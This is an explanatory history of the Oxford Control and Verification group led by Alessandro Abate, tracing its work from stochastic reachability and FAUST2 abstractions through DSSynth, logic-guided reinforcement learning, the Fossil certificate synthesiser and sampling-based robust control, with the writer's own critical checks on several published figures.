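# The Oxford Control and Verification Group (OXCAV) under Alessandro Abate

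## Abate's work at Berkeley and Delft, 2002 to 2013

The Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV) is a research group in the University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science, led by Alessandro Abate, Professor of Verification and Control. Its members work out how to prove that a system will behave safely when chance affects its behaviour, or when engineers know it only from data. OXCAV's home page describes its field as "safe AI and assured autonomy" and lists smart energy and systems biology among the applications. Abate began much of the group's mathematics as a doctoral student at Berkeley and continued it as an assistant professor in Delft, before moving to Oxford in 2013. St Hugh's College announced in *St Hugh's Fellow elected to the Professorship of Control Engineering* (2026) that Cambridge has elected him to a chair, though he will stay at the college until the end of 2027.

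### The basic ideas

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with software, that a model of a system meets a stated requirement. Testing a thermostat for a hundred days shows only how it behaved on those days, whereas a proof covers everything the model allows. When a model includes chance, the answer is seldom a plain yes or no, so the task becomes computing the probability that the requirement holds. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, including Abate, argue in their 2022 survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* that controllers designed this way need no costly validation afterwards. That is true only to the extent that the model is accurate, because a proof about a badly modelled heater may not hold for the real one.

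Most of these models are stochastic hybrid systems, which combine discrete modes (heater on or off), continuous quantities (temperature) and chance (someone leaving a door open). Air traffic, power grids and chemical reactions in cells are all examples. If someone can also act on the system, the natural model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

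Engineers write the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements over time. Its simplest sentences are "always A" and "eventually B", and "stay in A until you reach B" is slightly more complex. Omega-regular properties are requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, and they include everything that standard linear temporal logic can express.

A computer cannot list every temperature between 70 and 80 degrees, so much of this work uses an abstraction, a simpler and usually finite model built so that what is true of it is also true of the original, within a known error. Lavaei and colleagues insist that the error be known. Engineers have long divided continuous quantities into steps to get numerical answers, but often without any guarantee of how far off the answers are.

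Reinforcement learning (RL), which matters later in the group's history, means learning a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. The 2006 paper described below does not use RL, but its method also looks for the best policy in an MDP. That method needs to know the transition probabilities beforehand, whereas RL can work without them.

### From Padua to Delft

According to his *Bio Sketch*, Abate was born in Milan in 1978, grew up in Padua, and received a degree in electrical engineering from the university there in October 2002. He also studied at Berkeley and RWTH Aachen as an undergraduate. He then returned to Berkeley, where he worked on systems and control theory with Shankar Sastry and earned a master's degree in May 2004 and a PhD in December 2007. During those years he was also an International Fellow in the computer science laboratory of SRI International, a research institute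 in Menlo Park. He next worked with Claire Tomlin on systems biology as a postdoctoral researcher in Stanford's aeronautics and astronautics department.

From June 2009 to mid-2013, Abate was an assistant professor at the Delft Center for Systems and Control, part of TU Delft in the Netherlands. The title page of his April 2013 talk, *Computable analysis and control synthesis over complex dynamical systems via formal verification* (Abate, 2013), already lists both Delft and Oxford addresses.

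### Safety as an optimal control problem

Abate established his reputation with a paper published in March 2006, while he was still a student at Berkeley. *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* analyses how likely a system is to remain safe for a fixed time under the best possible control. He wrote it with Saurabh Amin (the first author), Maria Prandini of the Politecnico di Milano, John Lygeros (then at Patras) and Sastry.

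They first defined the model in discrete time. At each time step, the system draws its next mode at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the control input. It then draws its next continuous value from one distribution if the mode has stayed the same and from another if it has changed. Amin and colleagues show that the two draws combine into a single transition rule, which makes the model a controlled Markov process, in effect an MDP with a continuum of states. This lets them use half a century of theory on optimal control.

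The second step assigns a 1 to each moment a run of the system spends inside the safe set and a 0 to each moment outside, then multiplies these numbers together. The product is 1 if the run never left the safe set and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of staying safe. Textbook control problems add up costs over time, while this one maximises a product, but the usual method of solving backwards from the end, dynamic programming, still works.

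Write safe(s) for the function that is 1 when state s is safe and 0 otherwise, and V(k, s) for the best achievable probability of staying safe from step k to the final step N, starting in s. Then:

V(N, s) = safe(s)

V(k, s) = safe(s) × max over actions u of E[ V(k+1, next state) ]

At the last step, a safe state has value 1 because no moves remain. One step earlier, its value is the probability of still being safe after one more move under the better action, and the calculation continues in this way back to the start. Suppose one command leads to a state worth 0.9 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0.5 with probability 0.2, for an expected value of 0.82. If the other command has an expected value of 0.7, the current state gets 0.82, and the first command becomes the policy's choice for that state at that step. At step 0, the recursion gives the highest probability of staying safe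 from every starting state and, under a mild technical condition that always holds for a finite set of actions, a policy that attains it. The starting states that meet a 95% safety requirement are those with a value of at least 0.95.

Amin and colleagues tried this on a room with a heater. A command to switch the heater takes effect within the minute with probability 0.8, and random noise affects the temperature every minute. An ordinary thermostat that switches on below 70°F and off above 80°F lets the temperature leave that range on some runs, partly because of the delay and partly because of the noise. To find the best policy, they divided the safe range into 100 equally spaced temperatures and ran the recursion backwards over 600 one-minute steps. With two heater modes and two possible commands, they had to compute 240,000 expected values, which is little work for a computer.

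The best probability of staying within 70–80°F for all ten hours, averaged over starting temperatures and heater modes, was 0.991. It was 0.978 for 72–78°F and 0.802 for 74–76°F. In the narrowest range, no policy does better than about 0.86 from any starting point, because the control is too weak to counter the drift and the noise. In the last minute, if the heater is off, the best choice is to leave it off unless the temperature is close to the lower limit. Early in the ten hours, it is better to switch well before the temperature nears the limit.

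The printed parameters do not fit these results. Amin and colleagues give the random nudge a standard deviation of 1°F per minute. A normally distributed quantity falls within one standard deviation of its mean only 68% of the time, so nearly a third of all runs would leave a range 2°F wide in the first minute, whatever the policy. A probability of 0.802 over 600 minutes would then be impossible. The printed cooling rate does not fit either, since it would take a room from 75°F to below 69°F in one minute with the heater off. Either the program used smaller values than the text gives or it contained a mistake. The theorem does not depend on the example, but the three probabilities are best read as an illustration.

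In their 2006 paper, Amin and colleagues added a control input to earlier stochastic hybrid models, along with a recursion that computes the best achievable probability. The paper's references include continuous-time models of the same kind from 2000 onwards, and a 2003 paper that estimates collision probabilities for aircraft in discrete time. The University of Oxford is therefore too generous when it credits the 2006 paper, in *Influential paper receives HSCC Test-of-Time Award*, with laying the foundations for stochastic hybrid systems as a class of models. Lavaei and colleagues more narrowly credit the paper and its 2008 journal version with introducing the discrete-time model, although Abate is an author of all three.

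The award itself is better evidence because it came from outside. The conference where the paper first appeared, Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC), gives its Test-of-Time Award to the work at least ten years old that has proved "most visionary and impactful". A committee of three researchers, none of them an author of the paper, chose it for 2024, according to HSCC's award page. In November 2023, the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, had named Abate a Fellow for 2024, an honour it gives to fewer than 0.1% of its voting members each year. His citation, as quoted in the University of Oxford's *IEEE Fellowship awarded to Department of Computer Science Professor*, is for "verification and control of stochastic hybrid systems", the same line of work, begun in Berkeley, that the HSCC award recognised.

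### FAUST2 and the price of a grid

The 2006 paper replaced a continuous range of temperatures with 100 values and gave no bound on the resulting error. Much of Abate's next work was on bounding this error. He published an explicit bound in 2010 with Joost-Pieter Katoen, Lygeros and Prandini, and the Delft group spent the following years tightening it and implementing it in software.

The software is FAUST2, short for "Formal Abstractions of Uncountable-STate STochastic processes". Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014) described it in *FAUST2* in March 2014, after Abate had left Delft, but the first two authors were still there and the methods come from the Delft years. The user supplies a model, a number of time steps and the largest error they will accept. The program, which runs in MATLAB, cuts the state space into cells and picks one representative point in each. It then computes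 the probability of jumping from each point into every other cell. The result is a finite Markov chain, or a finite MDP if the model has a control input. The program can solve it directly or export it to established verification tools such as PRISM.

For a model without control, the error over N steps is at most

N × h × δ × L

where δ is the diameter of the largest cell and L is the volume of the state space. The constant h measures how sharply the odds of the next state change as the current state moves. If nearby states behave alike, h is small and one point can safely stand in for its whole cell. With a control input the program must also divide the range of possible inputs, and the one-step bound becomes 2 × (h × δ + h′ × δ′) × L, where h′ and δ′ are the corresponding quantities for the inputs. Since the user can always shrink δ, the program can in principle meet any error limit above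 zero.

In practice, a useful bound can require a very large number of cells, as the thermostat example shows. With the printed values and the range 70–80°F, h is about 0.22, δ is 0.1 and L is 10. The bound is then 0.22 for one step and about 131 for 600 steps, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1.3 million cells for a single temperature. Less noise would increase h, and therefore the bound, because the probabilities would change more sharply from one state to the next. The bound covers the worst case, so the true error in the 2006 figures may be far smaller, but only the bound is proved.

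Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues chose small demonstrations for the same reason. The first, a room with a water-cooling system, has two dimensions and covers three time steps with an error limit of 0.5. The second has two rooms and three dimensions, also over three steps. They set its error limit at 12 so that the grid would be coarse enough to see in a picture, although a limit that high guarantees nothing about a probability. They state that a smaller error takes more computing time.

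A more serious problem is that the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of quantities in the model. With 100 values for each quantity, one quantity needs 100 cells, three need a million and six need a trillion. The table of jump probabilities has an entry for every pair of cells, so even the table for the million-cell model has up to a trillion entries. Halving the error bound means halving the width of the cells along every axis, which multiplies their number by 8 in three dimensions and by 64 in six. Lavaei and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in the dimension of both states and inputs. The method is therefore feasible for two rooms but not for an office block.

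Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani (2014), in his thesis *Formal Abstractions for Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Systems*, called this the known bottleneck of the method and addressed it with adaptive grids. The program starts with a few large cells, computes the error in each and splits only those where it is too big. Splitting only the cell with the largest error each time gives the smallest model but takes longest, while splitting every cell above the limit is quicker but leaves more cells. He also developed smoother approximations within each cell and a separate treatment for systems in which chance affects only some of the quantities. He claims only to mitigate the exponential growth, which he regards as unavoidable once the space is partitioned. Later work from the group avoids the problem in other ways, including abstractions built from samples.

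### The Delft students and their funders

Sadegh Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani started his doctorate under Abate in September 2010 and defended it on 3 November 2014. Besides the grids, his thesis models a whole population of thermostat-controlled devices so that an electricity network operator can steer their total power use. After a research post with Abate in Oxford and another at a Max Planck Institute, he became a lecturer at Newcastle, according to OXCAV's *Current and Former Members*.

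Ilya Tkachev worked on a different weakness of the bound, the factor N. A requirement with no end date, such as "always stay safe", makes N infinite and the bound worthless. Abate's *Selected Publications* lists 2014 work by Tkachev and Abate on such infinite-horizon requirements. Lavaei and colleagues credit a 2013 paper led by Tkachev with extending the 2006 approach to regular and omega-regular properties. The method runs the system alongside an automaton that tracks how much of the requirement has been met, and applies the recursion to the pair. Tkachev's thesis, *Bisimilar stochastic systems*, was published in 2019, long after Abate had left, with Abate and Bart De Schutter as its formal supervisors.

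The second technical part of Abate's 2013 talk covered max-plus-linear systems, which model timing using only addition and taking the maximum. A train that waits for two connections leaves when the later one has arrived, so its departure time is the larger of two sums. Dieky Adzkiya (2014) wrote his Delft thesis, *Finite Abstractions of Max-Plus-Linear Systems*, on reducing such models to finite ones that existing tools can verify, with communication networks as the application. By 2018 he was in the mathematics department of Institut Teknologi Sepuluh Nopember in Surabaya, according to his address in Mufid, Adzkiya and Abate's *Tropical Abstractions of Max-Plus Linear Systems*.

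According to OXCAV, Sofie Haesaert was a doctoral student at Delft with Paul Van den Hof from 2012 to 2016 and spent part of that time visiting Oxford. She then went to Caltech, which is her address in Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate's *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement*, and later became an assistant professor in Eindhoven. Her 2017 paper with Van den Hof and Abate combines measured data with a model to verify a system, so the group's later interest in learning came partly from a student from the Delft years.

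European public money paid for most of this. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani thanks two European Union projects: MoVeS, on the modelling, verification and control of complex systems, and AMBI, on diagnostics and maintenance for buildings. Adzkiya names both, plus a Marie Curie grant called MANTRAS, which supported his research in full, and a VENI grant from NWO, the Dutch research council. The published version of *FAUST2* acknowledges MoVeS, AMBI and an Oxford source, the John Fell Fund.

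## Building the group at Oxford with Daniel Kroening, 2013 to 2020

According to his website, Abate started as a University Lecturer in Oxford's Department of Computer Science in mid-2013. Neither he nor OXCAV gives a founding date for the group. His students also belonged to a larger group in the department, Quantitative Analysis and Verification (QAV). QAV's undated list, *People*, includes Abate and Daniel Kroening among six academic staff, Hosein Hasanbeig and Andrea Peruffo among the doctoral students, and Elizabeth Polgreen and Dario Cattaruzza among former members.

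The earliest datable use of the name is a news item on OXCAV's home page about three papers due to appear at the AI conference AAAI in February 2023. The name is probably a few years older. On an undated page he wrote as a doctoral student, Peruffo calls himself a member of the "OxCaV Group" and mentions recent work that appeared in a journal in 2021. For most of the period from 2013 to 2020, then, "OXCAV" is a convenient label for Abate and his students, many of whom Kroening also supervised or worked with on a project.

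Kroening was a professor in the department from 2008 until 2020 and then became a senior researcher at Amazon, according to Magdalen College's *Professor Daniel Kroening*. He specialised in software verification, which uses programs to either prove that another program cannot go wrong or find an input on which it does. Abate knew how to model physical systems. Together they worked on controllers as software, and later on policies that a machine learns.

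### DSSynth and the counterexample loop

A digital controller reads its sensors at fixed intervals and calculates with a limited number of digits. Engineers often design one as if time were continuous and arithmetic exact, then program an approximation onto the chip, which can make a stable machine unstable. *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues, 2016) presented DSSynth, a program that designs the controller in the chip's own arithmetic from the start. It accounts for sampling, rounding, conversion between analogue and digital signals, and imprecise knowledge of the machine being controlled, which engineers call the "plant". Co-authors Iury Bessa and Lucas Cordeiro came from the Federal University of Amazonas in Manaus.

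DSSynth must find one controller that works for every plant within the stated tolerances. Checking every plant during design would be far too slow, so DSSynth uses counterexample-guided synthesis, a loop between two programs. The synthesiser proposes a controller that works for a short list of plants. The verifier then searches the whole range for a plant on which that controller fails. If it finds one, it adds the plant to the list and the synthesiser tries again. If none exists, the controller is correct for the whole range. The loop must end because a computer can represent only finitely many plants, though possibly an enormous number.

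The verifier also rounds numbers, so DSSynth checks each candidate twice. A quick check in fixed-precision arithmetic looks for counterexamples. A slower one replaces each number with an interval, rounded outwards so that the true value always lies inside it. When a candidate passes the quick check but fails the interval check, DSSynth adds digits to its model of the plant and starts again. Separating the checks made DSSynth about a hundred times faster on average than using a single combined check.

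Abate and colleagues use a published cruise controller for a car to illustrate the danger of rounding, but the coefficients they print make the system unstable even before rounding. They store the coefficients with 16 binary digits after the point, so that 2.72 becomes about 2.719986, and report that the system becomes unstable. Stability here requires every root of a certain polynomial to have a magnitude below 1. With the printed coefficients, the largest root already has a magnitude of about 1.04, and rounding changes it by less than 0.0001. Either the published controller was unstable to begin with or someone copied it wrongly. DSSynth's replacement does stabilise the same plant. Its largest root has a magnitude of about 0.45, so a disturbance eventually shrinks by more than half with every 0.2-second step.

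The benchmarks are better evidence. DSSynth found stable controllers for 20 of 23 problems, which included satellites, a helicopter and an inverted pendulum. The median time was 48 seconds, but the mean was about 42 minutes because four problems took more than two hours each.

A stable system can still swing outside its safe limits before it settles, so Abate, Bessa and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants*, added a safety requirement that every quantity stay within fixed bounds for ever. They tried two verifiers. The first simulates the system step by step, up to a time after which nothing new can happen. Because the model is linear, the simulation only has to start from the corners of the box of possible initial states, which means 16 corners for four variables. The second uses abstract acceleration, which computes in one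 go a set that contains every state the system could reach. In 2015, Cattaruzza, Abate, Kroening and Peter Schrammel had extended this technique to linear systems with inputs.

Step-by-step simulation solved eight of the ten benchmarks and abstract acceleration solved nine. Together they solved all ten. The paper reports a median time of 7.9 seconds in its introduction and 9.4 seconds in its results section. The 9.4-second figure matches the median of the 17 successful runs in the results table. Using the faster verifier for each problem, as the stability paper did, gives a median of about 1.7 seconds. Every model was linear and had at most four continuous variables, so these times don't indicate how long larger models would take.

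The loop in both DSSynth papers came from program synthesis, which generates programs automatically from a specification. The University of Oxford's *Pascal Kesseli* page lists a 2018 paper by Abate, Kroening, Polgreen and two colleagues on a variant of the general method. OXCAV later reused the loop for neural certificates.

### Turning a logical requirement into a reward

DSSynth needs a model of the plant, though the model can be imprecise. Hasanbeig's doctorate, which Abate and Kroening supervised, dealt with environments for which nobody has a model. Reinforcement learning can find a policy in such an environment, but only if someone supplies a reward, and a badly chosen reward produces a policy that scores well but does the wrong thing. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a January 2018 preprint, proposed writing the requirement in temporal logic and having a program derive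 the reward from it.

For example, a robot on a grid might have to reach A, then B, and never enter C. A standard algorithm turns this requirement into an automaton with four states. The automaton starts in "waiting for A", moves to "waiting for B" when the robot enters A, and then moves to "done" when the robot enters B. Entering B before A has no effect. If the robot ever enters C, even after reaching "done", the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there.

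As in Tkachev's earlier method, the automaton then runs alongside the system, here the robot, and the learner treats the robot's square and the automaton's state as a single combined state, such as "square 12, waiting for B". This lets the policy take into account what the robot has already done. On square 12, the best move may be to go left before the robot has visited A and to go right afterwards, which a policy based only on the square could not do. The program doesn't need to build the full table of combined states in advance, because it updates the automaton each time the robot enters a new square.

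Finally, the program gives a fixed positive reward whenever a move puts the automaton in an accepting state, and zero otherwise. Here "done" is the only accepting state. The robot gets no reward for reaching A, but after B it gets one at every step while it avoids C. Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each state, gradually passes this value back from "done" to "waiting for B" and then to "waiting for A". If the requirement has several goals to visit repeatedly, the program keeps a list of those not yet visited in the current round, rewards each one once, and refills the list when the round is complete.

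In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) call this the first model-free method of its kind, since earlier ones estimated the transition probabilities before looking for a policy. The main theorem, in the journal version of the same title (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023), is that for a discount factor close enough to 1, the policy that maximises expected reward also maximises the probability of meeting the requirement.

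The discount factor multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Suppose that a short route reaches B in 2 steps with a 10% chance of hitting C, that a safe route takes 20 steps, and that everything the robot earns after B counts as 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73 and the safe one 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, so the learner takes the short route. At 0.999 the values are 0.90 and 0.98, and it takes the safe one. The theorem gives no threshold for how close to 1 the factor must be, and the answer depends on the environment, which the user is assumed not to know. As a partial remedy, Hasanbeig and colleagues apply the discount only at steps that give a reward, so a long detour does not lower a route's value.

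The theorem also concerns the best policy, which the learner still has to find. Q-learning is guaranteed to find it only if there are finitely many states and actions, the learning rate follows certain rules, and the robot keeps trying every action in every state. The robot must also recognise A, B and C correctly. When a neural network replaces the table of values, as it must for continuous quantities, Hasanbeig and colleagues offer no guarantee that the learner will find the best policy.

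One of their experiments resembles the example above. A robot on 25 squares, with four possible actions, must keep visiting A and B while avoiding C. After 500 episodes, which took about six seconds of computing, the learner's estimated probability of success averaged 0.994 over ten trials. The verification tool PRISM calculated a probability of 1 from the true transition probabilities. Learning took 1,000 episodes with a larger type of automaton that earlier methods used.

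Results were worse on harder tasks. On a slippery frozen lake of 400 squares, with four regions to visit in order, the estimate after 7,000 episodes was 0.735 ± 0.235, while the true maximum was 0.972. In a Pacman game with over four million states, the estimate was 0.282 after 180,000 episodes and about 60 hours, and PRISM could not finish the calculation needed to check it. "Certified" overstates these results, because the proof covers only the limit of infinite learning, and the estimate after any finite run may be well off.

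### Safety while the agent is still learning

The main objection to the method is that the robot learns to avoid C by entering it. This is harmless in a simulator but could destroy a real helicopter. Hasanbeig accepts the objection in his thesis, *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020), and devotes a chapter to safety "during learning".

That chapter builds on *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020), in which Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening compare the learner to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off a little, lands at once, and hovers for longer only as confidence grows. Their agent starts with limited knowledge of how its own actions work and can observe which nearby states are unsafe. It uses this information to predict which actions are too risky and excludes them, so it explores only inside what they call a "safe padding".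 As it gathers experience, its predictions improve and the set of permitted actions grows. This answers the objection only in part, because the agent now needs some prior knowledge, which the original method did not, and its early predictions can be wrong.

In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) start from a policy already known to be safe. To bound the risk of a new policy, they use the largest ratio of its probability of choosing an action to the safe policy's probability of choosing the same action. If the new policy is never more than 1.02 times as likely as the old one to choose any action, then no run of 50 steps can be more than 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely as before. A 0.1% risk of violating the requirement becomes at most 0.27%. With a ratio of 1.1, the factor is 117 and the bound rises to nearly 12%, so over long runs the new policy must stay very close to the old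 one.

Cloete and colleagues estimate the safe policy's risk from sampled runs. They then train the new policy with a modified version of PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, that keeps it within a risk limit chosen by the user. Unlike the 2018 method, this gives a guarantee during training as well as afterwards. But it requires an existing safe policy, which may be the hardest part for a new machine.

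### Learning models from data, 2015 to 2019

The group was using data before it took up reinforcement learning. Haesaert's 2017 paper on Bayesian verification had already circulated in September 2015 as *Data-driven and Model-based Verification*. It deals with a system whose equations are known except for some parameters. Measurements make some parameter values more probable than others, and verification shows for which values the system meets its requirement. The total probability of those values is the confidence that the real system meets the requirement.

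Polgreen worked on the same idea in 2016 for parametric Markov chains, in which some of the transition probabilities are unknown. Suppose a machine is acceptable if it fails on fewer than 5% of its runs, and that before any tests every failure rate seems equally likely. After one failure in 100 runs, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 96% that the true rate is below 5%. In a realistic model, the unknown probabilities affect whether the requirement is met in a more complicated way, and software has to work out which values are acceptable. The result is a degree of confidence, which is weaker than a proof, and it depends on the equations having the right form. A poster and a talk by Viraj Wijesuriya in OXCAV's *Resources* show that the group was applying the approach to MDPs in 2018 and 2019.

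Abate and his students had been combining data with verification for more than two years when the first paper on logically-constrained RL appeared. In their earlier work they learnt a model from data and then verified it, whereas in the new paper they learnt a policy without a model. The group's move from control engineering to machine learning in these years therefore seems to have been gradual.

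### Energy, students and grants

Most of the group's applications outside robotics were in buildings and power grids. Abate's publication list includes Nathalie Cauchi's papers on when to service heating equipment, how to balance maintenance costs against occupants' discomfort, and how often to clean a biomass boiler. With Haesaert, she designed policies with guarantees for building automation. Peruffo modelled large populations of solar panels, which disconnect when the grid's frequency strays too far and can worsen a disturbance if many disconnect at once. His 2021 paper with Abate has two co-authors from RTE, the French grid operator, and Peruffo writes that the collaboration helped shape the EU's rules for connecting to the grid. Joe Brown, another doctoral student, worked with smart-meter data, and his team was runner-up for the best-paper award at the 2020 BuildSys conference.

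In *Software*, Abate lists StocHy, a program for stochastic hybrid systems, as joint work with Cauchi, and Axelerator, a program for abstract acceleration, as joint work with Cattaruzza. Hasanbeig stayed in Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher until 2021 and then joined Microsoft Research in New York. Polgreen went to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher and then became a lecturer at Edinburgh. Kroening continued to publish with Abate and Hasanbeig after he moved to Amazon, and their later work includes the 2023 version of the logic-guided RL paper.

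Kroening also brought in some of the money. Both DSSynth papers acknowledge CPROVER, his grant from the European Research Council. They also acknowledge a grant from EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences, and the EU project SC². SC² was shared among several universities and companies and brought together researchers on logical solvers and on computer algebra. In his thesis, Hasanbeig thanks Oriel College for its support.

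## Combining learning with proof, 2019 to 2026

Abate's students had earlier used data to learn models and policies. From about 2019 they also used learning to look for proofs. A neural network generates a candidate function that would prove the system safe, and a solver checks it. Nobody has to trust the network, because a bad candidate fails the check. The method also avoids the grid whose size had limited the Delft software to a handful of quantities.

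### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A certificate is a function over a system's states that proves a property of the system if it meets certain conditions. The best-known kind, a Lyapunov function, works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls whenever the system moves. A system that has one must settle, and checking the conditions does not require simulating the system.

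In a simple example system, x becomes 0.5x + y and y becomes 0.5y at each step. A natural first candidate is x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. It equals 2 at (1, 1) and 2.5 one step later, at (1.5, 0.5). Because the value has risen, (1, 1) is a counterexample.

The learner adds that point to its data and tries again, say with x² + 3y², which falls from 4 to 3 at (1, 1). One point proves nothing about the rest, so the solver has to consider them all. The fall in one step is

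0.75x² − xy + 1.25y² = 0.75(x − ⅔y)² + (11/12)y²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares and is positive everywhere except at the origin. No counterexample exists, so the system settles at zero from any starting point. If the second candidate had been x² + 1.7y², another round would have been necessary, because that function falls at (1, 1) but rises at (2, 3), from 19.3 to about 19.8.

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a system never enters a bad region. It is zero or more at every starting state, negative throughout the bad region, and can never go from zero or more to negative as the system moves. In the example, the function 4 − x² − 3y² is zero at (1, 1), never decreases as the system moves, and is negative wherever x is above 2, so a run from (1, 1) never takes x above 2. A system can have a barrier certificate without settling. A frictionless pendulum, for instance,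 swings forever, but its energy keeps it below a certain height.

Engineers could already compute such functions with sum-of-squares programming, which searches for polynomials that can be rewritten like the one above. It generally works only if the system's equations are polynomials too, and its numerical answers come without a formal guarantee. Neural networks can represent many more functions. Abate's group tried them, as did another group, which published a method called Neural Lyapunov Control in 2019.

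### Fossil

Abate, Daniele Ahmed, Alec Edwards, Mirco Giacobbe and Peruffo released their program, Fossil, in 2021. Its learner trains a small neural network on sample points to produce a candidate, with a penalty wherever the candidate breaks a condition. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas has a solution, then searches the whole region for a point where the candidate fails. This is the counterexample loop of DSSynth, with a neural network generating the candidates. Because Fossil searches a continuum, its loop may never end, unlike DSSynth's, so the program stops after a set number of rounds.

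Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) increased the number of properties the program can prove from two to seven in *Fossil 2.0*, which they presented at HSCC in 2024. For example, it can prove that a system reaches a target while avoiding a bad region and then stays near the target. It can also design the controller at the same time, which took 50 seconds for an inverted pendulum. However, one of the model's two controls changes the angle directly, which makes it easier to balance than a real pendulum.

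They ran both versions ten times on each of four older benchmarks. On one barrier problem the 2021 version succeeded once, in 100 seconds, while the new version succeeded every time and took 7 seconds on average. The gains for Lyapunov functions were smaller. Of 17 further benchmarks, Fossil 2.0 solved 12 in all ten runs and the other five in at least seven.

How Fossil compares with sum-of-squares tools is less clear. In a journal paper also called *Fossil 2.0*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2026) write in one place that the first version of Fossil outperformed those tools and in another that the results were "comparable".

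If Fossil fails to find a certificate, that proves nothing about the system. Both papers use a tutorial example in which x changes at the rate y − x³ and y at the rate −x, with a network that can represent only quadratic functions. The system settles at the origin, but no quadratic function decreases along the system's motion at every point other than the origin, which is the condition that Edwards and colleagues state. For instance, x² + y² is momentarily constant whenever x is zero. With these settings, an exact solver would reject every candidate, and the user would have to choose a richer network.

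The main limit is the solver. In the 2026 paper, Edwards and colleagues say that it restricts the number of quantities in the system and the size of the network. In their benchmarks, one problem with three quantities took 42 seconds on average, of which the learner used 0.03 seconds. The only benchmark with more than three quantities had eight. It took about two minutes on average and used a network that computes a linear function, the easiest kind to check.

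By then Peruffo had left Oxford. TU Delft's entry for the 2026 paper lists him in Manuel Mazo's team at Delft and Edwards at Oxford.

### Checking larger networks

An SMT solver is slow here because it works with the network's exact formula. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, including Abate, 2025) uses simpler bounds. The method divides the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. For each triangle, it computes one linear function that is never above the network's output and one that is never below it, and it bounds the network's slope in the same way.

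A linear function takes its highest and lowest values over a triangle at the corners, so the program only has to check those points. If the pessimistic bound meets the condition at every corner, the condition holds on the whole triangle. If the optimistic bound breaks the condition somewhere, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to give an answer, so the program splits the triangle along its longest edge and checks both halves.

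For two systems with two quantities each, the new method checked networks of 128 neurons in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. The SMT solver dReal, which Fossil can also use, took about 11 and 30 minutes on the same networks. dReal ran out of time on a drone model with three quantities, which the new method checked in 25 seconds, and on a network of 512 neurons, which the new method checked in 145 seconds.

These results largely solve the problem of network size, but not that of the number of state variables. No test had more than four variables, and the one with four, a cart balancing a pole, took 36 minutes and about three million regions. Dividing the state space brings back the growth in the number of regions that limited FAUST2, although the program splits regions only where necessary.

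Other researchers are working on both halves of the loop. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that methods of this type bound the slope too loosely, and propose tighter bounds. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which cites both versions of Fossil, has a language model propose the certificate and uses an SMT solver or the proof-checking language Lean to verify it.

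### Planning with unknown noise

Fossil works only when the system's equations are known and contain no randomness, so a drone in gusty wind needs a different approach. Engineers often assume that such disturbances follow a bell curve, which describes turbulence poorly. In *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021) assume only that they have samples of the noise, from measurements or a simulator. Thom Badings, the first author, was then at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and the paper appeared at AAAI in 2022.

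They go back to a grid, but give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number, which produces an interval MDP. PRISM then looks for the policy that does best when every probability takes the least favourable value in its range. If the guaranteed chance of success is too low, the program doubles the number of samples and tries again.

The ranges come from a theorem that adapts earlier work by Licio Romao, Kostas Margellos and Antonis Papachristodoulou. The user chooses a small number β, and for each transition the computed range contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − β. This holds for any noise distribution if the samples are independent and the distribution does not change over time. For example, if β is 0.01 and half the samples land in a particular cell, the range is about 0.31 to 0.69 with 100 samples and about 0.46 to 0.54 with 3,200.

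In the main experiment, a drone had to reach a goal within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle. Badings and colleagues divided its six-dimensional state space, with three dimensions for position and three for velocity, into 25,515 regions. The policy sent the drone along a short, narrow route in light turbulence and a longer, safer one in heavy turbulence. With 3,200 samples or more, the method guaranteed at least a 75% chance of success in heavy turbulence.

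They also tried the simpler method of treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. In 10,000 simulated flights, that version did much worse than its calculated guarantee, while the version with intervals always met or exceeded its guarantee.

The confidence guarantee is weaker than Badings and colleagues state. They apply the chosen level to the whole plan, but the theorem establishes it only for each interval separately, and the drone model has at least nine million transitions. Summing the chances of error shows that 99% confidence in a million intervals at once would require a β (the chance of error allowed per interval) of one in a hundred million. The interval [0.46, 0.54] would then widen only to about [0.44, 0.56].

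They also assign probability zero to any cell that no sample reached, which is a harder problem. With 3,200 samples, the theorem would allow the probability of reaching such a cell to be up to 0.4%. A rare gust could therefore push the drone into an obstacle that is unreachable in the model.

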